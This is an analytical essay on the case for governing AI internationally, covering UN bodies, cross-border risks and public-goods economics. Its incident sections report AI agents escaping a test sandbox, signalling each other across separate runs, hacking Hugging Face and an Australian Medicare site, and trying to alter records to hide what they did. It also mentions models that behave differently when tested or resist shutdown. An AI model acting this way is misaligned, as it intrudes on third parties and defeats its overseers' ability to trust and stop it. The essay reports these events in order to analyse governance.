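# Why AI risks may call for global governance: the common-good argument and the peace and stability argument

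## What is the case for governing AI internationally?

International AI governance is the attempt by states, companies and international organisations to agree on how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Most binding rules on AI are still national or regional. Many scientists, governments and United Nations (UN) officials think such rules are not enough for the most powerful systems, for two main reasons. The common-good argument is that safety from AI benefits everyone, and that states and companies acting alone will provide too little of it. The peace and stability argument is that competition over AI, and AI systems themselves, could bring states into conflict. People often make both arguments together, but they rest on different premises, so one could be wrong even if the other is right.

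### Who builds frontier AI

General-purpose AI means systems that can each do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming, translation and making pictures. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) defines it similarly. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year can be ordinary the next.

A few companies build these systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Companies working alone produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. American institutions contributed to 50, Chinese institutions to 30 and South Korean ones to 5. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, and "notable" is a broader category than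 "frontier", so the figures probably understate how concentrated the frontier is. Hardware production is even more concentrated, since one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, are close in capability. In March 2026 the best American model led its Chinese rivals by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Developers are also disclosing less about how they make their models. They withheld the training code for 80 of 95 models, and without it independent researchers struggle to check claims about safety.

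### Governance without a world government

Global governance means rules, institutions and shared practices that coordinate states and companies worldwide. It differs from a world government, a single authority that could give states orders and enforce them, which hardly anyone in this debate proposes. Critics object that global governance would be undemocratic. In *The case for global governance of AI*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2024) replies that they have assumed a world government, and an undemocratic one. Global governance can take forms such as international agencies, councils and agreements between states. Aviation and nuclear technology already have common international rules.

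International AI governance is looser than either. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, followed the negotiations up to mid-2025 and found that companies and civil society groups take part in many of them, but states still set the agenda, negotiate and carry out the results. Those results are largely "soft law", or commitments without legal force. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that cooperation should make national approaches stronger and more compatible "without imposing a single model".

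The UN has moved toward governing AI in small steps. Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that seven countries belonged to all of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and that 118 belonged to none. In September 2024 all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to more cooperation on AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess the evidence each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days. The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases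 preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The first Dialogue met in Geneva that month with delegations from 163 countries, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). In November 2026, after a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to start talks on an AI Risk Management Framework, which he wanted within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

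None of these steps sets binding limits on developers. The General Assembly told the Panel to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and confined the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. That line is awkward because, as Guterres pointed out in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, the same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield. The new bodies therefore suit the common-good argument much better than the argument about peace, which older forums have to take up.

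### Three meanings of "common good"

People use "common good" in at least three ways, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

In moral discussions, "the common good" means the shared welfare of humanity. On this basis, Coeckelbergh argues that people have a responsibility to ensure AI benefits humanity as a whole because it has become so influential. Since AI's effects cross borders, he argues, only global cooperation can fully meet that responsibility.

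Economists mean something narrower. They sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Combining these properties gives four kinds of good. The examples here come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, who chose them to fit relations between countries.

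| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an oil reserve that crosses a border | Club good: a satellite network |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resource: ocean fish | Global public good: the eradication of a disease |

Blomquist and colleagues label the lower left cell "common good", as some economists do, but "common-pool resource" is the safer name because the cell has no special connection with human welfare. Common-pool resources also need different remedies from public goods. A fishery collapses when too many boats take from it, so the remedy is to limit the catch, whereas a campaign to eradicate a disease fails when too few countries contribute, so more of them need to do so. Despite its name, the common-good argument is based on treating safety from AI as a global public good, like the eradication of a disease. Such a good benefits people in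 all countries, no one can be kept from enjoying it, and one person's use leaves no less for others.

The common-good argument is also about safety rather than AI itself. Stanford HAI found that in 2025 developers most often released notable models through an interface that lets customers send requests to the model. A company that sells access can also refuse it, which makes such a model look like a club good. When people say that the world should manage AI "as a global public good", they are usually proposing who ought to benefit. That may be a good proposal, but it does not describe what kind of good AI is now.

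One of the argument's main terms is "externality", which means a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in choosing it. According to allAfrica, someone at the Barbados summit asked the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and she said yes. The bank's loss would be an externality, and making the company pay is one way to return the cost to the people who made the choice.

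Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. A collective action problem occurs when each member of a group does what suits it best, and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. AI companies may face this problem, since a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have little reason to go first. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, backed the idea without helping to work out the details.

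### The common-good argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

- **C1.** Some serious risks from frontier AI cross borders, so that a system built in one country can harm people in others.
- **C2.** Protection from those risks is a benefit that people in all countries share. No one can be shut out of it, and one country's safety does not use up another's.
- **C3.** A state or company that acts alone pays the full cost of its precautions and gets only part of the benefit, so it takes too few of them.
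- **C4.** Coordination among states worldwide can make up the shortfall, and national rules or deals among a few states cannot.
- **C5.** So safety from AI calls for global governance.

C1 is an empirical claim that depends on which AI risks cross borders. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks the worst ones do. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control, where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Governments get much of their evidence on such risks from large expert assessments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had more than 100 expert contributors, and 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated an adviser.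 The UN's Scientific Panel wrote another assessment. Bengio led the first and co-chairs the Panel, so agreement between them is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups would be.

C2 depends on whether AI safety is a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues think safety knowledge often behaves like one, but they note that the means of producing it, such as computing power and specialist staff, do not.

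They also supply the reasoning behind C3. A company pays for safety out of its own profits while the benefits spread to everyone, so each company or country can hope to rely on the efforts of others. The size of the resulting shortfall in safety spending has to be calculated, and C3 would be false if one large power gained enough from safety to pay for all of it alone. Rivalry may widen the shortfall, so it matters whether competing states take too little care.

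The case for making governance global depends on C4, and three questions bear on whether C4 is true. The first is whether global safety depends on the weakest effort, the best effort or the combined effort. If the least careful developer sets the level of safety for everyone, almost every country that could host such a developer has to join, but far fewer do if a single successful contributor can protect the world. The second is whether national rules or agreements among a few states would be enough. The third is whether states could verify and keep an agreement once they had signed it.

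Coeckelbergh argues that justice requires a framework for governing AI that covers everyone. National rules already make matters better for some people, such as citizens of the European Union, but they do nothing for people who live elsewhere. On this view, the case for global governance does not need the premise, which some people would add, that nations left to themselves will race to the bottom and compete without regard for safety or ethics. That premise resembles Thomas Hobbes's view that individuals would live in misery without a state. The case also does not depend on machines ever matching human intelligence.

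This is a good reply on moral grounds, but it is in tension with C1 and C2. If national rules protect the people who live under them, the problem is that protection is unfairly distributed, but if the harm crosses borders, even good national laws do not protect those people. Someone could therefore accept the fairness complaint and reject the public goods claim, or the reverse. Each is probably right about different harms. A biased hiring system mainly harms people where an employer uses it, while an AI agent that breaks into foreign banks harms people in other countries.

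Any agreement also needs some shared view of the problem. Coeckelbergh is fairly hopeful about this because countries with different values have built human rights institutions together, and their ethical frameworks for AI are surprisingly similar. But in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg describes a disagreement, mainly between developed and developing countries, over which dangers matter, and a common list of values will not settle it.

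### The peace and stability argument

The second argument starts from rivalry between states.

- **P1.** Advanced AI can change how much power states have relative to one another, and it changes how fast and by what means they act in a crisis.
- **P2.** Those changes raise the danger of conflict. A state that expects to fall behind has reason to race, and perhaps to attack while it still can. AI systems in military roles could also escalate a crisis that no government wanted.
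- **P3.** No state can remove the danger by holding back alone, since its rivals may not follow.
- **P4.** States could agree on limits, and each could check that the others were keeping to them.
- **P5.** So peace calls for agreed restraint on AI.

Guterres gave a version of this argument to the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he named three risks: the use of AI in war, including its possible connection to nuclear command systems; AI-driven falsehoods, which make it harder for enemies to agree on anything; and an uncontrolled race driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. The harm he tied to the race was tension over minerals, energy and water. Even if that tension is real, it falls well short of the claim in P2, because a dispute over resources does not show that a state would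 go to war for fear of a rival's AI.

P1 is about power between states. At the Barbados summit the day before, Guterres had called AI the cause of the biggest transfer of power in human history, but allAfrica's account makes clear that he meant a transfer from states to a small number of companies and people. If companies took power from all governments equally, that could be alarming for other reasons without giving any government a new motive to attack another.

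P1 and P2 describe two ways AI could lead to war, and the evidence for each is of a different kind. The race for advanced AI could lead to war, depending on what governments would choose to do if they expected the balance of power to shift. AI systems could also set off a crisis that no state intended, depending on how the systems behave and how commanders who rely on them act under pressure. If either danger is serious enough, it may also be a matter for the UN Security Council, which has primary responsibility for international peace.

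Blomquist and colleagues count a low risk of world-scale war among the global public goods, but treating the peace and stability argument as part of the common-good argument would obscure a difference between free riding and arms races. Free riders neglect safety because they expect others to provide it. A state in an arms race may be quite willing to do its share, and keep racing only because it cannot be sure that its rival would stop. Sharing the burden helps with free riding, but a state that fears its rival needs assurance that the rival will stop too.

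It is unclear how many states need such assurance. Guterres said in Barbados that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to turn AI into weapons. If so, a treaty between two governments might remove most of the danger described in P2, and P3 would support restraint without showing that it has to be global. P4 is harder to avoid, because a state that could not tell whether its rival was cheating would have good reason to refuse the agreement, even if it accepted P1 and P2.

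## Which AI risks cross borders?

According to C1, some serious risks from frontier AI cross borders, so people in one country can suffer from someone's choice in another. Harm can travel in three ways. A person can use an AI model to attack people abroad. A model can spread to other countries when its developer publishes it or a thief copies it. And an AI agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, can do things in another country that its operators never asked for. Until recently, most of the evidence on such agents came from laboratory tests, but in 2026 some of them broke into real organisations.

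### What the UN's Scientific Panel found in July 2026

Most countries are affected by decisions about frontier AI that are made elsewhere, because very few have the computers to build it. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) looked at the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025. The United States had 75% of their computing power, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. The count leaves out any clusters that companies or states have hidden, but these would have to be enormous to change the shares much. If a government is worried about how a developer trains or tests a model, that developer is probably outside its jurisdiction.

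The Panel reviews existing research. Its members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, and they set out where scientists agree and disagree. They broadly agree on the text, though no member has to endorse every line. The text is therefore a good guide to what specialists accept, but a weaker one to what happens inside AI companies, because the companies design most of the safety tests themselves and mostly choose which results governments see. Another limitation is that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings.

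The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Reliable evidence is hard to get because models improve faster than researchers can write hard enough tests, some models have memorised the answers to public tests, and some can detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

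The Panel's own report soon became an example. When it came out on 1 July 2026, the Panel could cite laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. OpenAI already knew by then that models in one of its tests were escaping from their closed environment. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw the escapes in late May and let the test continue. Outsiders learned of this in August.

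Taken alone, the dilemma would justify acting against almost any imaginable harm, since proof could always arrive too late. It is a much stronger reason to act when the harm would be hard to undo. A government that waits for evidence that a hiring tool is biased can still withdraw the tool and compensate people, but it could do neither with an epidemic.

### Misuse

Biological weapons are the clearest example of a risk that crosses borders, because a contagious virus engineered in one country would spread to others. How much AI adds to this risk is harder to say. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, found that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. This does not show that a novice could make one. A weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical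 skill, and Bengio and colleagues thought it difficult to judge how far those obstacles still hold people back. The case for worrying about AI here therefore rests on how bad the result could be and on developers' inability to rule out that their models would help. That seems enough to justify precautions, but the evidence is weaker than it is for cyberattacks.

Bengio and colleagues found that both criminals and groups linked to states already use AI to break into computers. Attacking a foreign bank over the internet is about as easy as attacking a local one, and the attacker, the victim and the model's developer may be in three different countries. Defenders can use the same AI skills to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and nobody yet knows which side gains more overall.

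The gains will probably be uneven across countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expects poorer countries to suffer more from misuse because they have less capacity to resist it and recover. It also found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A company might test its safeguards thoroughly in English and still fail to stop someone from using its model to run a mobile payment scam in a local East African language.

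States already cooperate against computer crime and epidemics, and they would need to do so even if AI did not exist. But AI gives them another place to intervene, because a developer can watch for suspicious users, withhold a model, or train it to refuse dangerous requests. Almost every government that wants developers to do these things has to ask a foreign company.

### Copied models

Those safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. Some companies publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. The Panel rates such a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none", because users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and the developer cannot see what they do with it. Open models are about three to six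 months behind the best closed ones, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). A company can hardly take back an open model once it has released it.

That lag gives a rough idea of what a purely national safeguard can achieve. Suppose one country makes its developers keep a dangerous ability behind strict controls, and all of them obey. If a developer elsewhere publishes a comparable model three to six months later, the rule has only delayed the danger by that long. The delay may still be well worth having, since defenders can use the time to repair their systems. It could be longer or shorter in practice, because the estimate is for overall ability and a particular dangerous skill may spread at a different speed.

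Open weights also have large benefits, many of them for countries that will never build a frontier model. A ministry can run an open model on its own computers, keep sensitive data in the country and adapt the model to local languages, and no foreign company can cut off its access. Perrigo reports that many of the largest technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter in July 2026 urging the American government not to ban such models. A rule against all open weights would therefore do a lot of harm, much of it to countries with little computing power. A rule covering only models with specific dangerous abilities would do much less harm, though someone would have to test for those abilities before release.

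Theft would remove the lag, since the thief would get the frontier model itself. People everywhere therefore have a stake in how well a handful of companies protect their computers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents read 956 secrets, such as login credentials, stored on its systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents did not steal any model weights, but a skilled human thief with the same access might have.

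### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The agents got that access during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI launched about 1,200 agents on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks built from real software flaws, and that some of the tasks were effectively impossible. To measure what its models could do, the company had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse to hack. Several models took part, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally.

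The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet connection. When they could not solve tasks by the intended means, they looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. OpenAI (2026) explained in an update to its first disclosure that the agents then reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw.

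The agents looked for answers in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were in those systems from 11 to 13 July, according to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*. Axios reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code collections. They also got into a customer's account at Modal Labs, another technology company, according to OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026). No human directed the individual steps, and none of the agents alerted anyone.

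*How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. OpenAI, the operator, detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and said on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published an independent investigation. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents had shown an interest in altering the records of their own work to hide what they had done.

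On 21 September, the UN's Scientific Panel released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the incident. The Panel offers two explanations, which may both be true. The less serious one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity by isolating its network badly, handling credentials carelessly, and being slow to notice and respond. Companies know how to fix such failures. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

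The more serious reading is misalignment, in which a capable system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want. Most software faults become rarer as the software improves, but misalignment can get worse, because a system that is better at planning is also better at pursuing the wrong goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel as describing the goal in this case as "'cheating' on an evaluation" and concealing the evidence, with the escape from the sandbox a step towards it. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, said researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allowed it, and that all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

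In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for its brief, the Panel did not predict severe loss of control or give a probability or date for it. It also refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. OpenAI stopped these agents, but that does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

The July incident was at most a partial loss of control. The agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, so the company could still switch them off. If they had taken their weights with them, nobody could have been sure of stopping them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell nonetheless counts the incident as a significant loss of control. Whether it was one depends largely on how reliably people must be able to stop a system to count as controlling it. OpenAI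 could stop the agents once it noticed them, but that took some time.

Other researchers were less impressed. In Hindustan Times' *Primarily a PR story*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the affair a public relations story. On this view, OpenAI calls its technology dangerous so that investors and governments will conclude that it is powerful. It is sensible to be suspicious when a company announces how formidable its products are, but Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI did, outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour, and it is hard to see how OpenAI gained from admitting that it had ignored warnings in May. Thickstun's doubts have more force against the idea that the agents had turned on their makers, because OpenAI had asked them to hack and had lowered their safeguards first. An agent that hacks the wrong target in a hacking test has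 made a smaller departure from its instructions than one that starts hacking during an unrelated task.

The incident is also limited as evidence for C1 because it mostly involved American companies. The agents' route did not depend on which country the servers were in, and the Panel notes that such failures can cross national borders, but that is an inference. A breach in Australia, which became public two months later, is more direct evidence.

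### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an internal model could find information about public spending on medicines. On 18 June the agent tried to get data from a website where Services Australia, a government agency, publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, it got round the site's repeated blocks and opened files that were not public.

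The damage seems to have been slight. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The Australian government has said that the agent also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators are still looking into. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* reports that three other Australian public bodies may have had similar intrusions. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called the incident possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

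Australia complained mostly about how it found out. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while searching its records for misaligned behaviour. It took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia, which it did by emailing a public mailbox that officials checked once a day. OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia then took five days to pass the message to the country's cybersecurity authorities. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worry in Canberra. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

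So for 84 days, Australia's knowledge of an intrusion into its own government depended on whether an American company looked for it, found it and chose to tell Australia. Other governments are in the same position. A state that discovered the intruder before hearing from the company might have mistaken it for an attack by a rival state. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six cases, and Tom's Hardware noticed that the Australian case was not among them. The framework has a slower track for cases that affect outsiders, partly for security reasons. It makes some sense not to publicise a vulnerability before it is fixed, but the slower track also means that the public may hear last about the cases that harm outsiders.

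According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release. These cases are awkward for regulators because many AI rules apply when a company puts a product on the market, and these models had not been released. Constantin reports that the European Union's rules may not cover the research model that OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face breach. If so, a country could ban the sale of a model, and that model could still hack systems there during a test elsewhere.

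A company can learn from its own accidents, but the Panel observes that no one company or country sees enough accidents to recognise every emerging pattern. This would be a reason to share reports internationally even if every incident so far had been minor.

### Are most AI harms domestic?

These cases are unusual, and a critic could say they distract from the harms AI does every day. An employer's biased software turns away qualified applicants, a chatbot encourages a vulnerable person's delusions, and companies stop hiring young people for work that AI can do. The people harmed usually live in a country whose government could act, and that government is likely to understand local needs better than an international body would.

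The Panel's own evidence supports much of this. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, though the two findings may not cover comparable groups of workers. If the Panel is right, national policy has a lot of influence over how AI affects jobs. Discrimination is already illegal in most countries, so victims of biased software often need a way to find out how it reached its decision and a court that will hear their case.

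Even when a chatbot comes from a foreign company, a national government can set conditions for the service or forbid it, as it would with a foreign car. The Panel describes a 14-year-old American boy who died by suicide after becoming attached to a companion chatbot. It calls for laws that give companies a reason to build safer systems, and a national parliament can pass such laws. Critics are right that most of the harm AI does today is not a reason for global rules. The exceptions are harms that start locally and then spread. For example, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse circulate online wherever they were made, and offenders can retrain open models to produce more of them.

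The objection does not refute C1, because C1 is about some serious risks, not most harms. It does rule out the common shortcut of listing everything that worries people about AI and concluding that AI needs global governance. Countries may have reasons to help each other with domestic harms, including the reasons of justice that Coeckelbergh gives, but the common-good argument is not among them.

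### A test for international rules

A risk needs international rules if it could seriously harm people outside the country where someone makes the decisive choice, and if those people's government could not protect them at a reasonable cost, whether by improving its defences, banning a product or regulating how the product is used. Prompt notice and compensation may be enough if the harm can be repaired afterwards, but irreparable harm requires rules that apply earlier, to how developers build, test and release their models.

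| Example | Could serious harm reach people abroad? | Could their government protect them alone? | Rules needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice uses a model to help make a contagious pathogen | Yes | No | International, before the harm |
| A developer publishes the weights of a model that is very good at hacking | Yes | Only partly | International, before release |
| An agent breaks into a foreign government's computers during a test | Yes, though the known harm is minor | Only partly | International, at least on notice and liability |
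| A foreign company's chatbot encourages users to harm themselves | Yes | Usually, by regulating the service | Mainly national |
| Employers hire fewer young people because of AI | Mostly no | Largely | National |

Some of these verdicts are less clear-cut than they look in a table. A large market can make a foreign chatbot company change its product, but the company may leave a small country rather than comply. A risk that is domestic for the European Union could therefore be international for Barbados. Small countries might solve this by setting conditions together, without needing the whole world to join them.

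The agent is also a difficult case. Australia could have had better defences, and perhaps a country should expect foreign attempts to break into its systems. But an ordinary burglar runs some risk of arrest, whereas here the decision to run the test, the computers and the only people who knew about the breach were all outside Australia. A duty to give prompt notice would have placed little burden on OpenAI. If agents became able to damage hospitals or power grids, notice after the event would no longer be enough, and this example would belong higher in the table, with the pathogen.

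Severe loss of control would clearly meet the test, since nobody has proposed a way for one country to protect itself from an AI system that no one can stop. But the test depends only on where the harm would fall and who could prevent it, not on how likely it is. Since the Panel refused to give a probability, states could agree that none of them can provide protection alone and still not know how much they should be willing to spend on it.

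## Is AI safety a global public good?

A government that cannot protect its people from foreign AI still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the danger. Other governments would share the benefit, so it may be tempted to leave the spending to them. Economists have studied this temptation since the 1950s in their work on public goods. Two premises of the common-good argument come from that work, namely that AI safety is a public good (C2) and that states and companies acting alone will pay for too little of it (C3).

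### From public spending to AI

AI safety lies somewhere between a purely public good and a purely private one. Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public spending dealt with non-rivalrous goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others. He called them "collective consumption goods". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Richard Musgrave added the test of excludability, which is whether people can be kept from using a good, in 1959. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* describes how critics complained that few of the things governments pay for fit Samuelson's definition. A public hospital, for instance, serves each patient less well as more of them arrive. Samuelson agreed, and answered that purely public and purely private goods are two extremes, with most real goods somewhere in between.

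Within a country, a government can pay for public goods by taxing the people who benefit, and its laws bind even citizens who voted against them. Nobody can tax the whole world, and a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. *Global Public Goods* (Kaul, Grunberg and Stern, 1999), a book from the UN's development agency, applied the idea of public goods to problems that cross borders, such as HIV, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. It argued that much of what countries called foreign aid was really spending on goods that everyone shares. Nordhaus (2015), a climate economist, was more pessimistic and thought that neither markets nor governments have an effective mechanism for dealing with global public goods.

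In 2024 several groups applied the idea to AI. Chinese institutions presented a report on AI safety as a global public good in Shanghai in July, as Blomquist and colleagues record. In September the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a joint statement in Venice. The participants included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the meetings with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957.

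IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warned that malicious use or loss of control of advanced AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. It concluded that because these risks are global, safety must be recognised as a global public good. It proposed that governments prepare together for emergencies, for example by registering models and reporting incidents. Developers of the most capable models would have to present a "safety case", a detailed argument that the system is safe, before releasing it. Governments and philanthropists would fund independent research into safety and into ways of checking developers' claims. The version Gardels printed sets an eventual target of a third of AI research and development for this work, while another copy has only "a significant fraction".

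Global risks do not by themselves show that AI safety is a global public good that needs global governance. A danger can threaten everyone and still be fully addressed if someone has a strong enough reason to pay for protection alone. Whether states would pay too little depends on costs and benefits, which the Venice scientists did not discuss. Blomquist and colleagues took up the question six months later in a paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, though they treat the public goods view as a framework worth investigating rather than an established result.

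### Why states acting alone buy too little

People buying a private good such as bread each stop when another loaf is worth less to them than its price. A public good is different because everyone enjoys the same unit at once, so another unit is worth the total of what it is worth to each of them. Samuelson's condition is that the efficient amount is the point where this total has fallen to the cost of one more unit:

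b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c

Here b₁ is the benefit of one more unit to the first state, b₂ the benefit to the second, and so on, and c is the unit's cost. A state spending its own money counts only its own benefit, so it stops buying when that benefit equals c. This is too early, because its own benefit is only part of the total. If its benefit is below c from the start, it buys nothing.

An invented example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that ten states can each buy one unit of safety at a cost of 1, and that every unit gives each state a benefit of 0.3. If all ten buy, each pays 1 and receives 3, for a net gain of 2. But a state that drops out while the other nine keep buying gains 2.7, because it pays nothing. A state that buys alone pays 1 for a benefit of 0.3. Whatever the others do, each state does better by not buying. So no state buys, and together they miss a gain of 20.

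All ten governments in this example understand the danger and agree about it. Better evidence about AI risk would change the result only if it convinced at least one government that a unit was worth more than 1 to that government alone.

Now suppose that one of the ten states is much larger and gains 1.2 from each unit. It buys its unit alone, because 1.2 is more than 1, and the other nine each get 0.3 for nothing. In his 1965 work on collective action, the economist Mancur Olson called such a group "privileged", meaning that at least one member gains enough from the good to provide some of it without help.

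Even a privileged group usually ends up with too little of the public good. The large state would buy all the safety the world needed if every unit were worth 1.2 to it and it could buy as many as it liked, but in practice the first precautions tend to achieve the most. Suppose it can still buy any number of units, but each is worth less to it than the one before, by a tenth of the first unit's value.

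| Unit of safety | Worth to the large state | Worth to all ten states | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.20 | 3.90 | 1 |
| Second | 1.08 | 3.51 | 1 |
| Third | 0.96 | 3.12 | 1 |
| Eighth | 0.36 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Ninth | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1 |

The large state buys only two units, although the ten states together would gain from eight. It could threaten to buy none unless the others contributed, but they might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would leave the large state worse off.

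The states could fix this by splitting the cost in proportion to what each gains. The large state would pay about 31% of the price of every unit and each of the others just under 8%, and at those prices all ten would want exactly eight units. But nobody can observe what a public good is worth to someone else, a problem Hammond traces to Samuelson's original paper. A state whose bill depends on how much it values safety has a reason to understate that value. The problem is particularly difficult with AI because the UN's Scientific Panel would not put a probability on severe loss of control. A government that claims to be unworried may be bargaining or may mean it, and other governments have no agreed estimate against which to check the claim.

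This simplified example assumes that a unit of safety is equally useful whoever provides it, which would be wrong if the least careful developer determined how safe everyone was. It also leaves out rivalry, which could make taking a precaution a greater disadvantage if a competitor used the time to get ahead.

### Would the United States, China or a company pay alone?

A state gains from paying for a precaution by itself if its share of the worldwide benefit, multiplied by the ratio of that benefit to the cost, is greater than 1. The large state in the example receives 31% of the benefit, and the first unit of precaution is worth 3.9 times what it costs. The product is 1.2, so the state would pay for that unit by itself.

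The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's economic output. If it would also suffer a quarter of the losses from an AI catastrophe, it has reason to pay alone for any precaution whose benefit to the world is more than four times its cost. For China, with about a sixth of world output, the benefit would have to be about six times the cost, and for Barbados more than ten thousand times. Output is a crude measure of what a country has to lose. If losses were instead proportional to population, the United States would bear only about 4% of them, and its threshold would rise to about 25 times the cost.

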